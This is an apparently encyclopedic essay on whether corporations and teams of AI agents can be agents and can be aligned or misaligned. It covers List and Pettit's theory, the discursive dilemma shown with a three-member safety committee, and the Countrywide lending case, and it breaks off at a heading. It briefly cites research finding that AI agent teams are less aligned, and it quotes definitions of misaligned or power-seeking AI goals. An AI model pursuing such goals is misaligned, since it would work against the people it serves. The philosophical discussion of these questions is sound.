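# Group Agency and Alignment: Whether Corporations and Multi-Agent AI Systems Can Be Aligned or Misaligned

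## What makes a group an agent, and what it means to call one misaligned

Group agency is the capacity of an organized group to hold beliefs and goals of its own and to act on them as one unit. Philosophers who defend the idea attribute this capacity to firms, courts, universities, churches and states, and hold that a group's beliefs and goals can differ from those of its members. The term "alignment" comes from artificial intelligence (AI) research. Roughly, an AI system is aligned if it acts, or tries to act, as certain people want it to, and misaligned if it does not.

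*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of misalignment to whole teams of AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on their own. Critics of large companies say something similar about firms. It is not obvious what such judgements describe. The group may be an agent with bad goals. It may be part of a process that pushes outcomes in a bad direction with no agent behind it. Or there may be only individuals, human or artificial, acting under bad rules. The answer affects what to repair, since changing an agent's goals will do little against a pressure that nobody intends.

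### The conditions of agency

The most widely used account of group agency comes from a 2011 book by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates it as three conditions. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. And it can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. In List's example, I go to the kitchen because I want tea and believe there is some there.

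A firm could meet the same conditions in a different way. Its accounts and forecasts may work as beliefs, its adopted targets as goals, and its managers' orders may turn both into action. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, adds that the members must combine to pursue shared goals across varied scenarios, which rules out a group that can only repeat one routine.

These conditions are easy to meet, and some systems exceed them by much more than others. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the dust level has a low degree of agency on this profile, while a speck of dust that drifts along a similar path has none. Chai and Railton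 also note that an organized group can both consist of agents and be an agent. On this view, the useful question is often how much agency a system has, not whether it is an agent, and some researchers now try to quantify this.

### The intentional stance

We can't observe a firm's beliefs directly, so we need a test for whether it meets the conditions for agency. The usual test relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. A volcano fails the test because physical laws and mechanisms predict its behavior better. A person passes, and theorists of group agency say many firms do too.

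List accepts successful prediction as evidence that a system is an agent, but he defines an agent as a system that meets the three conditions. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, compares the test to a driving licence, which indicates an ability to drive but is not itself that ability. The disagreement with Dennett matters most for doubtful cases. Suppose a trader predicts share prices rather well by saying that the market "wants" lower interest rates. On Dennett's view, enough success of this kind would make the market an intentional system, whereas on List's view it would be a reason to look for states that represent and motivate, which the market might not have.

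List argues that we should take group agency literally, not as shorthand for what managers or shareholders want. His first premise is that social scientists cannot make sense of some organized groups without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as rational actors, for example, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. His second premise is that if explaining an entity's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in thinking the property real, as we are with gravity. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is open to dispute because a model can be convenient without being indispensable. If members vote strategically because they foresee how the group will combine their votes, a forecaster may have to model the members individually to predict what the group will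 do.

This account of agency is functional, so it doesn't require the group itself to be conscious. It identifies a belief or goal by its role in guiding action, regardless of what kind of system holds it. List distinguishes biological, electronic and social "hardware" for agency, and none of the conditions mentions experience. Chai and Railton make a similar point about the law, which regulates corporations without assuming that they have a unified psyche or moral emotions. A corporation can outlive all its members, own property that belongs to none of them, and pay a fine as a unit.

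### Groups that are not agents

Most groups fail the test. People on a beach who all run for cover when it starts to rain have similar beliefs and wishes, but "they wanted to stay dry" only summarizes what each person wanted. List gives the example of pedestrians who happen to be on a street at the same moment, where ascribing a goal to the whole collection explains nothing further.

Shared action comes closer to group agency. Workers on strike coordinate, may share an intention, and together achieve what none could alone, yet List still locates the agency in the individual workers. A trade union with a constitution, an executive and a strike fund is a better candidate for a group agent than the strike it calls. Organization matters more than harmony, since List allows that the members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its direction. The group particularly needs an aggregation rule,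 a procedure that turns the members' judgements or preferences into those of the group. Simple rules can fail because majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other, a problem called the discursive dilemma.

An agentless optimization process reliably pushes outcomes in one direction, although nothing in it represents or pursues that direction as a goal. Natural selection, for example, can darken a population of moths on sooty trees without anything in the process aiming at dark moths. Such a process can look purposeful because it keeps producing the same sort of result, but it has no motivational state.

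### A bearer and a standard

An alignment verdict is a judgement that a system is aligned, misaligned or neither, relative to stated people, interests or instructions. It needs a bearer, which is the thing being judged, and a standard. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that rival conceptions of alignment often differ about what researchers are trying to align, as well as about the target. The bearer is harder to identify when the verdict is about a group, because "the company is misaligned" might refer to the chief executive, the bonus scheme, the board or the firm itself.

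Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, asks "aligned to what?" and cites five candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Whom a system is aligned to matters as much as the type of target. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is that a model may be aligned to its user but not to society. A firm may likewise serve its shareholders faithfully at its customers' expense, so the claim that it is "aligned" or "misaligned" is neither true nor false until someone names the standard.

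Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) model this relativity mathematically in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. They define misalignment in a population as the probability that two randomly chosen agents hold incompatible goals in a given problem area. If 100 agents split evenly between two mutually exclusive goals, the score is about one half; if they split evenly between four, it is about three quarters. The same two agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. However, the score measures conflict within a population, not between a group and outsiders. A cartel whose members all agree to fix prices would score zero unless the population also included its customers.

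### Judging what a system does and judging its goals

On the behavioural reading of alignment, a system is aligned if its conduct meets the standard. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes one version, on which a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour matches what its users or developers want. Shen and colleagues judge AI teams this way, against written specifications of ethical behaviour. An evaluator can apply this reading to any team whose output can be compared with a rule, without deciding whether the team believes or wants anything.

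On the motivational reading, alignment depends on a system's goals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known version in the post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*: an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who does their best but misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect still counts as aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. Trying requires having goals and acting on them, so it seems that a group must be an agent to be misaligned in this sense.

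Not all definitions of misalignment are clearly motivational or clearly behavioural. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) collects several. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, which is plainly a motivational definition. Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, so this definition requires objectives too. Leonard Dung's definition covers a model that pursues goals, has values or optimizes an objective function. The last option might include a process that has no goals in the ordinary sense, depending on how strictly one reads "optimizes".

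The main argument for looking past behaviour is that a system can behave well without responding to moral reasons. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that behavioural compliance may not amount to robust alignment, particularly in the most capable systems. A system trained on a fixed reward signal might act as if it were responding to moral reasons while lacking the process that makes something a response to reasons. The paper grants that whether anyone can tell the difference in a given system is an open empirical question, which partly explains why experimenters prefer to measure conduct. But anything with an output and a rule to compare it with can be judged aligned or misaligned by its behaviour, even a badly timed traffic light, so such a judgement cannot by itself show that a group is an agent.

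### Harmful, misaligned and neither

Harm does not establish misalignment on either reading. Großmann observes that an aligned system may cause harm by accident, while a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If the evaluator works out what was intended only after the damage, almost any bad result will count as "unintended", and the charge of misalignment becomes impossible to refute. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers might reasonably have called it aligned. If Transformers later contributed to some great harm, a standard based on eventual consequences would reclassify the system as misaligned. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, an idea drawn from negligence law, which judges an act by what one could have known at the time.

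The passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures and sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to fit. List discusses the case, following Pettit, and takes it as a reason to hold companies themselves responsible. It is less clear whether the company was misaligned. Judged by the passengers' safety, its conduct was failing even before the ship sank, because its procedures were unsafe. But showing that its *goals* were at fault would require showing that it gave safety too little weight, and sloppiness can also come from incompetence. Blame would also require meeting List's conditions, which are the capacity to make and act on normative judgements, access to the relevant information, and control over the choice. A group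 might therefore be misaligned without being fit to be held responsible.

On the motivational reading, a group is better described as neither aligned nor misaligned if nothing in it could hold a goal. Definitions tend to count such groups as one or the other. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. Taken literally, that makes the crowd on the beach misaligned, because as a crowd it is not trying to do anything. Kierans and colleagues make the opposite error. In their model, an agent with no goal conflicts with nobody, so a population without goals scores zero, which they interpret as perfect alignment. A group that is neither is not necessarily safe, since an agentless process may do more damage than a misaligned firm.

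### Corporations and AI systems as non-human agents

List's 2021 paper compares corporations with AI systems. Both are distinct from individual human beings, can pursue goals more or less autonomously, and can make a large difference to the social world. List even suggests that group agents are a special case of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. If so, questions about AI systems have precedents in our long experience with companies. List proposes, for instance, that regulators should allow powerful corporations and autonomous AI systems to operate in high-stakes settings only where structures exist to secure responsibility for what they do.

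List acknowledges a limit to the parallel. A corporation consists of its human members, and its attitudes depend on theirs, whereas an AI system's human designers only create it and can then leave it to run.

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) object to the whole approach. They deny that agency is a property one can locate or measure in an individual, and treat it as a status that emerges from social interactions and varies with the observer and the legal setting. They also argue that a company has a motive to persuade the public that its model is an agent, because it can then shift blame onto the model. List's account partly answers this second objection, because recognizing a group or an AI system as an agent does not excuse the people who carried out its actions, authorized them or designed the system. The first objection is more fundamental, and a realist like List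 can only reply that ascribing agency to groups and AI systems remains useful for explaining what they do.

List compares a single corporation with a single AI system and says little about populations of AI agents. He remarks in a footnote that research on multi-agent systems typically studies how agents interact, and less often asks whether agency emerges at the level of the whole system, but he does not pursue the question. A population of AI agents resembles both a corporation and an AI system, because it is made up of members, as a firm is made up of employees, and those members are software. The three conditions do not exclude such a population. A shared file could hold the group's beliefs much as a ledger holds a firm's. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes up the question List leaves open, and counts a group as a collective agent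 when we can successfully predict its joint actions by treating them as rational and goal-directed.

### Four questions to ask of a group

1. **Does the group have beliefs of its own?** The evidence would be records or procedures that settle what the group treats as true, and that go on doing so when individual members leave or disagree.

2. **Does it have goals that differ from its members'?** A group can be an agent while wanting just what its members want. But a difference shows most clearly that the goal belongs to the group, and it allows a group to be misaligned when its members are not.

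3. **Does it change its means when one is blocked?** This is Pettit's flexibility turned into a test. It is not conclusive, since a population of bacteria can evolve its way around one drug after another with no goal at all. An agent can drop a plan because it expects the plan to fail; selection has to wait for the failures.

4. **Does a verdict on the group add anything to verdicts on its members and its rules?** If someone who knew only the members and the rules could predict the behaviour equally well and would know what to repair, then "the group is misaligned" is a convenient abbreviation. If that person would miss something, the group has some claim to be the bearer of the verdict.

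## A committee whose majority votes contradict each other

A group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements even when the group has only three members and all of them vote honestly. Suppose a manufacturer's safety committee, with members A, B and C, votes on three statements about a product. A thinks the product is dangerous and wants to withdraw it. B also thinks it is dangerous, but would rather print a warning on the box. C would withdraw a dangerous product but thinks this one is safe.

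| | The product is dangerous | If it is dangerous, we withdraw it | We withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The committee has found the product dangerous, accepted a policy of withdrawing it if it is dangerous, and voted to keep it. This can happen because each majority consists of different people: A and B find the product dangerous, A and C accept the policy, and B and C vote against withdrawal.

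Scholars of law and economics first noticed the problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) repeats a case from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and conduct that would breach it. One judge accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only that the conduct would breach it, and the third accepts both. If the judges vote directly on liability (a conclusion-based rule), the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the contract and the breach separately and derive liability from the results (a premise-based rule), the defendant loses. List and Pettit call the wider problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that tries to give reasons for its decisions. In the safety committee, a conclusion-based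 rule keeps the product on sale, while a premise-based rule withdraws it even though two of the three members would keep it.

### The impossibility theorem

It is natural to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a fairly broad kind will do. They consider procedures that take each member's yes-or-no judgements on a set of connected propositions and return a set of judgements for the group. They place three conditions on the procedure:

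- Universal domain: the procedure must give a result for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: it must not matter who holds which judgements. If B and C swapped ballots, the result would have to stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition must depend only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

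The group's judgements must also be rational, meaning that they are complete (for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows logically from what it already accepts). The theorem is that no procedure can meet all these demands if the group has at least two members and the agenda includes two basic propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. List and Pettit note that other logical connectives give similar results.

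The safety committee's votes show why. In standard logic, the policy "if it is dangerous, we withdraw it" is false only when the product is dangerous and the committee keeps it. Three statements each have exactly two supporters: the product is dangerous, if it is dangerous we withdraw it, and we do *not* withdraw it. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can count, and systematicity means that this number must count in the same way for all three statements. The committee must therefore accept all three or reject all three.

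If the committee accepts all three statements, the danger and the policy together entail withdrawal, which contradicts the third statement. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept their negations: the product is not dangerous, the policy statement is false, and we withdraw the product. But the policy statement can be false only if the product is dangerous, which the committee has just denied. Universal domain bars the committee from ruling this combination of ballots inadmissible.

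The argument also applies to rules other than majority voting. A rule that required unanimity, or one that always adopted the minority view, would still have to treat the three statements alike. List and Pettit extend the argument to larger odd-numbered groups by adding members in pairs whose votes balance. In even-numbered groups, a tie is enough to create the problem, because when a proposition and its negation have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither.

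Systematicity is the most doubtful of the conditions, and List and Pettit concede that it is demanding. A committee may have good reasons to treat a finding of fact differently from a decision about what to do. But later theorems replace systematicity with other conditions and still reach impossibilities, so rejecting it doesn't remove the difficulty altogether. Alexander and Morley (2021) object more broadly in *Accounting for groups* that the theorem's conditions do not naturally describe how groups work. Real committees talk before they vote, and people change their minds. The safest reading of the theorem is that a group that wants rational judgements has to give up at least one of the theorem's other conditions.

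### What the committee can give up

The committee might give up universal domain by talking until its members' views are close enough for majority voting to work. List found that majority voting is consistent if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent. The safety committee can't be lined up this way because C is alone on the danger, B on the policy and A on the withdrawal, so all three would have to stand at one of the two ends. Discussion could change that, for example if A convinced C that the product is dangerous, but List and Pettit are cautious about whether deliberation brings people's views closer.

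Giving up anonymity means giving somebody authority. A chair could decide everything or step in only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think company directors often play such a role, and that the possibility of a shareholder revolt acts as a check on them.

A group can also give up completeness by adopting only judgements with very wide support. If there are *k* propositions to vote on, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* ensures consistency. With three propositions, the threshold is above two thirds, so fewer than a third of the members reject each proposition that the group accepts. At least one member must then accept all of them, and since that member's judgements are consistent, the group's are too. In the safety committee, two votes out of three are not enough, so the committee has no view on the danger, the policy or the withdrawal. List and Pettit warn that such a group would usually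 be unable to get anything done. The safety committee's lack of a view is in effect a decision to keep the product on sale.

The committee could also give up consistency by accepting its majority votes and everything that follows from them, which would commit it both to withdrawing the product and to keeping it. Or it could give up deductive closure by accepting the majority votes but not the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit dismiss both options because such judgements could hardly guide action.

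The premise-based rule gives up systematicity. Members vote on the danger and the policy, and the committee infers from the results whether to withdraw the product, ignoring members' votes on withdrawal itself. Contradictions can return if a group has many logically connected premises, but not with only two, because any two majorities share at least one member, whose views are consistent. The rule doesn't guarantee completeness, however. If the majority had found the product safe, the premises would not have settled whether to withdraw it, since a firm can withdraw a safe product for other reasons.

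It is also unclear what makes something a premise. The committee could start from the policy and the vote against withdrawal, and infer that the product is not dangerous. Or it could start from the judgment that the product is dangerous and the vote against withdrawal, and infer that it does not accept the policy. Each choice respects two majorities and overrides the third. The same three ballots can thus lead the committee to withdraw the product, to keep it and believe it is safe, or to keep it and believe it is dangerous. List and Pettit admit that nothing independent marks a proposition as a premise, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Whoever drafts the agenda may therefore have more influence than any voter.

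### From a voting rule to attitudes of the group's own

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit use the dilemma to argue that group agents have minds of their own. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, quotes the main steps of their argument before criticizing them. A group that follows the majority on every issue may commit itself to conflicting actions, so it cannot generally meet the conditions of agency. The theorem extends this problem to other simple ways of combining votes issue by issue. A group that meets the conditions must therefore form its attitudes in some other way, and these attitudes may differ from those most of its members hold.

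List and Pettit think this can happen without any mysterious extra force, because a group's attitudes *supervene* on its members' contributions, which means that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something in those contributions differs. But the dependence is holistic. The group's attitudes depend on the members' attitudes on many propositions taken together, so one can't always infer the group's view of a proposition from the members' views of that proposition alone.

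Suppose C on the safety committee comes to agree with B completely, and now thinks that the product is dangerous but that a warning is enough. A still votes for withdrawal, and B and C still vote against it. But a majority now rejects the policy, so the premise-based committee keeps the product instead of withdrawing it as before. An observer could therefore predict the committee's decision from the members' votes on the danger and the policy, but not from their views on withdrawal alone.

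A group can even hold a judgement that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees who jointly own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise and so opposes the sacrifice. But each premise still wins by two votes to one, so under a premise-based rule the company gives up the pay rise though all three oppose it.

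### What follows for alignment verdicts

The safety committee's premise-based rule works in the customers' favour, since it overrules two members who would have kept selling a product that most of the committee thinks is dangerous. But the rule can also work against customers. Suppose the committee may release a new product only if the tests were adequate and the benefits outweigh the risks. One member doubts the tests, another doubts the benefits, and the third doubts neither. Two of the three would refuse to release the product, but a majority accepts each premise, so the committee releases it.

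If the tests were inadequate and the product injures people, the committee has failed the customers, although two of its three members would have rejected the release if they had decided alone. Some members were wrong about the tests, but nobody changed their mind, voted dishonestly or had a bad motive. On the behavioural reading of alignment, this is a counterexample to the composition of alignment, the claim that a group made of aligned members is itself aligned.

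The example is weaker on the motivational reading, because the committee was still trying to release only safe products, and a well-meaning assistant who makes a mistake counts as aligned on Christiano's definition. To be misaligned in this sense, the group must pursue something different from what its members want, and votes on policies can lead to that. When the original committee gives priority to its judgment that the product is dangerous and its vote against withdrawal, it abandons the policy of withdrawing the product if it is dangerous, even though A and C both support that policy. If the committee then acts without the policy, it gives safety less weight than most of its members do.

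In both examples, replacing the members with more conscientious people would do little good, because the new members could disagree in the same pattern. One would have to change the voting rule or the order of the agenda instead.

### The individualist reply

An individualist can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the committee has a judgement. On the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's account of institutional action, only individuals are agents, strictly speaking. "The committee withdrew the product" means that several people brought about the withdrawal by playing their parts under rules they accept. Under those rules, one person's signature may count as the committee's decision, but a person still signs. In the example, A, B and C agree to abide by the votes on the premises, a clerk works out the result, and a manager recalls the stock. B and C go along with a decision they opposed, as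 people on committees often do. We can describe everything that happened without referring to any agent besides these people.

Spiegel reaches a similar view by drawing on the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human cooperation as individuals adjusting their intentions to a common goal. People who hunt an antelope together each take a role in a plan that they all know they share. On Tomasello's interpretation, chimpanzees that hunt monkeys in a group are each trying to catch the prey for themselves. For Spiegel, Tomasello's account explains even elaborate group behaviour without assuming that groups exist in addition to their members. On this view, the dilemma shows only that one way of combining the members' views has failed. The members then assent to some output anyway, whether or not they notice the failure.

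Spiegel also argues that supervenience cannot prove that group minds exist, because the claim that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes already assumes that groups have attitudes. This seems right. A football league's final table depends on all the results together, so a team can win the league after losing both its matches against the runner-up, but this gives us no reason to think that the table has beliefs. List and Pettit also compare groups with brains, since we explain people by their beliefs and not by their neurons. Spiegel replies that we have separate reasons to believe in individual minds but not in group minds.

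Another of Spiegel's comparisons, with the laws of heat, is less convincing. Those laws describe a gas more simply than an account of its particles does, but physicists can reduce them to statistical mechanics. Spiegel infers that the convenience of talking about group agents is no evidence that they exist. However, people who accept the reduction still think that gases have temperatures. Similarly, even if a group's attitudes reduce to facts about its members and their rules, the group could still really have them.

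*Redundant realism* is a name for roughly that position: group agents exist, but facts about them add nothing to the facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) contends that List and Pettit's main argument is invalid. List and Pettit observe that groups must often believe what few members believe, and that a group's belief in one proposition must often depend on its members' attitudes to others. They conclude that facts about groups are not readily reducible to facts about members, and that nobody could predict the group facts from the individual ones. The safety committee shows why this does not follow. Its decision does not match its members' views on withdrawal, but anyone who knows the three ballots and the rule can easily work out the decision.

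Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, also challenges realism about group agents, and argues elsewhere that List and Pettit neglect strategic interaction between members. Such interaction can affect the safety committee's decision. Suppose B and C care only about keeping the product and know that the premise-based rule applies. If B submits a copy of C's honest ballot, the committee no longer finds the product dangerous, and the recall fails. If C instead copies B's honest ballot, the policy loses its majority, and the recall fails again. But if both do this at once, they swap ballots, the totals stay the same, and the committee withdraws the product. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing what B and C expect each other to do, which supports Moen's doubts about how well we can predict a group's behavior by treating it as a single agent.

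Pettit holds that a group agent comes into being when individuals undertake to reason at the collective level. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that this undertaking seems to require an agent that already exists. The safety committee can easily avoid this problem, because A, B and C can each agree to the premise-based rule as individuals. But this solution concedes that individuals' actions explain how the group began, and an individualist will ask at what later point the extra agent appeared.

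The dispute affects whom we hold responsible. A US regulator fined Facebook about $5 billion for privacy violations, and Spiegel objects that such penalties can fall on employees who knew nothing about the wrongdoing. Spiegel would prefer transparent structures in which particular people answer for particular tasks. List and Pettit reply that holding the group responsible gives its members a reason to change how it works. Their reply fits the committee that released the unsafe product. Two members opposed the release and the third sincerely supported it, so punishing any of them for bad faith would be unjust. Still, a regulator could order the committee to change its voting rule without assuming that the committee believes or wants anything.

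### Pettit's answer, tested on the committee

In a 2014 reply to critics who call group agents fictions, Pettit distinguishes three versions of the charge and rejects them all. One version holds that talk of a group's beliefs is only a metaphor, like calling the sky angry. Pettit answers that organized groups do function as agents. The safety committee's case partly supports this. Once the committee has voted, staff recall the product and tell customers that it is dangerous, and if the recall fails they may publish a warning instead. The committee's finding plays the same role here that a belief plays in a person. But one vote followed by one recall is weak evidence, since a checklist could produce the same sequence.

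Another version holds that the agency we ascribe to a group belongs to some particular person or persons. This is true of a committee whose chair decides everything. The premise-based safety committee's three judgements are exactly A's, but A has no special power there, and with different ballots the committee's judgements would match someone else's. The employee-owners are a clearer case, because their company accepts all three premises and the sacrifice, a combination that none of the three employees accepts. Pettit's position is stronger wherever a group combines its members' views by a rule like the premise-based one.

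On the remaining version, group agents are fictions because a theory of the social world can do without them. List and Pettit have defended group agents by arguing that it is often too hard to predict a group from facts about its members, just as it is too hard to predict a person from facts about neurons. This defence fails for a single meeting of a three-member committee, because the prediction is easy. A redundant realist and someone who denies that the committee is an agent can both explain everything about the meeting.

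Pettit's case is stronger when the group has a history. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Unlike a new party, it has earlier judgements on record that it must uphold or revise. The safety committee would be in a similar position if it adopted its policy in January, found the product dangerous in June and considered withdrawing it in September, after D and E had replaced B and C. D and E would never have voted on the policy or the danger. But if the committee regularly followed its minutes, someone who had read them could predict the withdrawal while knowing nothing about D and E except that they respect the minutes.

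An individualist will say that this exception explains everything, since it involves only the minutes and people who respect them. That is true, but the explanation now relies on a recorded judgement that the product is dangerous, which guides what happens next even if the current members don't share it. On a functional account of belief like List's, this is much of what it takes for the committee to believe something. Whether a given committee is like this depends on how it behaves when the record conflicts with its members' wishes. If D and E would quietly shelve the recall in such cases, an observer would learn more from studying them than from studying the minutes.

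## Countrywide Financial: whether a firm itself can be misaligned

A large company's behaviour is harder to work out than the decision of a three-member committee, which follows from the members' votes and the voting rule. Thousands of people act for the company, and few of them see the combined effect of their actions. Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender based in California, made more than 4.4 million home loans between 2004 and 2008. In December 2011 the US Justice Department accused it of charging African-American and Hispanic borrowers more than similar white borrowers, and settled the case on the same day for $335 million. Researchers have since based an experiment with teams of AI agents on the case.

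No court decided whether the accusation was true. The consent order between the Justice Department (2011) and Countrywide states that there was no factual finding, and the defendants denied every claim of discrimination. But the allegations had some support. Two federal bank regulators had separately found reason to believe that Countrywide was discriminating, and the department examined data on more than 2.5 million loans.

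### How some borrowers came to pay more

Countrywide set a loan's initial price from the borrower's credit record and other objective facts, then let its loan officers and outside mortgage brokers vary the interest rate and fees. In the speech announcing the settlement, *Assistant Attorney General Thomas E. Perez Speaks at the Countrywide Financial Corporation*, Perez alleged that the firm gave the officers and brokers no guidance on using this discretion and did not monitor it for compliance with fair-lending law. As a result, according to the department, more than 200,000 African-American and Hispanic borrowers paid more than white borrowers for reasons unrelated to their credit.

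The difference on a single loan could be small. At the press conference, Attorney General Eric Holder gave an example from Los Angeles in 2007, reported by the property news service Inman (2011). A qualified African-American borrower with a $200,000 mortgage paid on average about $1,200 more in fees than a similarly qualified white borrower, or 0.6% of the loan. The borrower would probably never find out, and a loan officer with a few dozen customers might not notice a pattern either. Finding it required comparing many loans, which the firm could do but its customers could not.

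Staff and brokers also had discretion over the type of loan. Subprime loans, designed for people with weaker credit, often carried penalties for early repayment and interest rates that jumped after two or three years. The department alleged that Countrywide allowed brokers and employees to put applicants into subprime loans even when the applicants qualified for cheaper prime loans under its own rules. The odds of getting a subprime loan were more than twice as high for African-American and Hispanic borrowers who came through brokers as for white borrowers with similar credit. Perez said in his speech that more than 10,000 borrowers were steered this way, while Perez (2012), in *The Attorney General's 2011 Annual Report to Congress*, gives a figure of more than 12,000. On average, the loans cost them tens of thousands of dollars extra.

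Illinois had brought its own suit in 2010, which the federal settlement also resolved, and its allegations include more detail about pay. National Mortgage Professional's *Illinois AG files lending discrimination suit against Countrywide* reports that the state alleged Countrywide issued rate sheets with the interest rate each borrower qualified for, but let employees and brokers sell loans at higher rates. They could also raise the rate indirectly, for example by adding a prepayment penalty or increasing the cash a borrower took out when refinancing. The pay structure rewarded them for selling subprime and high-cost loans. Under the alleged arrangement, a loan officer had both the freedom and a financial reason to depart from the rate sheet.

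It is less clear what Countrywide knew. A Justice Department press release says the firm was aware that its fees and rates discriminated against minority borrowers but failed to impose meaningful limits. Perez, however, alleged that the firm did not monitor discretionary pricing for fair lending, so if it knew of the problem, it probably learned of it some other way. It could have learned from Federal Reserve examiners, who began reviewing its pricing in 2006, or from the Federal Reserve's referral of the matter to the Justice Department in 2007. That July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide sued in race bias case*, private plaintiffs filed two suits in two days, one of which attacked the system of discretionary surcharges. In September 2007, Countrywide moved to dismiss a suit with the same complaint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Miller v. Countrywide*.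 The suits contained only allegations, but Countrywide could hardly have been unaware of the question after mid-2007, and the department's pricing claims run through 2008.

The $335 million went into a fund for borrowers, which comes to less than $1,700 for each of the 200,000. By then Countrywide belonged to Bank of America and no longer made home loans, so most of the order's other requirements would apply only if it resumed making them. It would then have to adopt policies and monitoring to prevent discrimination, and let the department review them. Some of the money went to housing and community groups instead of borrowers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Countrywide Financial Corporation* lists about $15 million in such payments from the fund in April 2016.

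### Which acts were the firm's own

The philosopher Peter French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) offers a test for when an act belongs to a company and not only to people inside it. French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. An organizational chart sets who may decide what and who answers to whom, and recognition rules determine whether a decision counts as the corporation's. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement for a board vote, and others are the company's established policies. If the right people reach a decision by the right procedure, and the decision carries out an established policy, then on French's account the corporation acted intentionally and for its own reasons. The people involved may have had different reasons. For example, an executive might vote for a merger hoping for a promotion, while the company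 merges to grow.

By this test, Countrywide itself marked up the loans. A loan officer who added $1,200 in fees held a position with authority over prices and used discretion that company policy gave them. An officer who forged a borrower's signature would have acted outside the company's structure. Brokers are harder to classify because they were not employees and had no position on the organizational chart. But Countrywide chose to fund the loans they arranged, and its employees could approve brokers' requests for exceptions to its lending guidelines.

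However, the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. To earn more money, Countrywide charged a borrower the price its officer had proposed. It also charged African-American and Hispanic borrowers more than white borrowers. By French's test, charging the proposed price was intentional, but it does not follow that the racial disparity was. The department alleged that company policy permitted markups, but not that the company had a policy instructing staff to set them by race.

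Perez also alleged that Countrywide had a strategy of targeting African-American and Hispanic communities to expand and dominate lending there. Such a strategy would count as a corporate goal on French's account, but it doesn't imply a goal of overcharging those borrowers. A lender with fixed prices could have followed the same strategy and given more people access to credit.

A separate claim in the case fits French's account better. The department alleged that when a married person applied for a loan alone, Countrywide's policies effectively required the other spouse to give up all rights in the home. Here the policy itself caused the harm, regardless of the attitudes of the employees who handled the paperwork. Countrywide adopted a new policy around June 2008, which suggests it could correct an unlawful practice when it chose to.

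French later proposed a principle for harm that nobody intended. In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), he argued that agents should change their behaviour when they learn it has caused harm, and that if they don't, we may hold them to account for the earlier harm as if they had intended it. If Countrywide knew about the pricing gap and left its policy alone, this principle would count against it. But a firm can also fail to adjust because its managers dispute the statistics or cannot agree on a remedy, in which case its inaction would be weak evidence of what it wanted.

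### What a firm knows and intends in law

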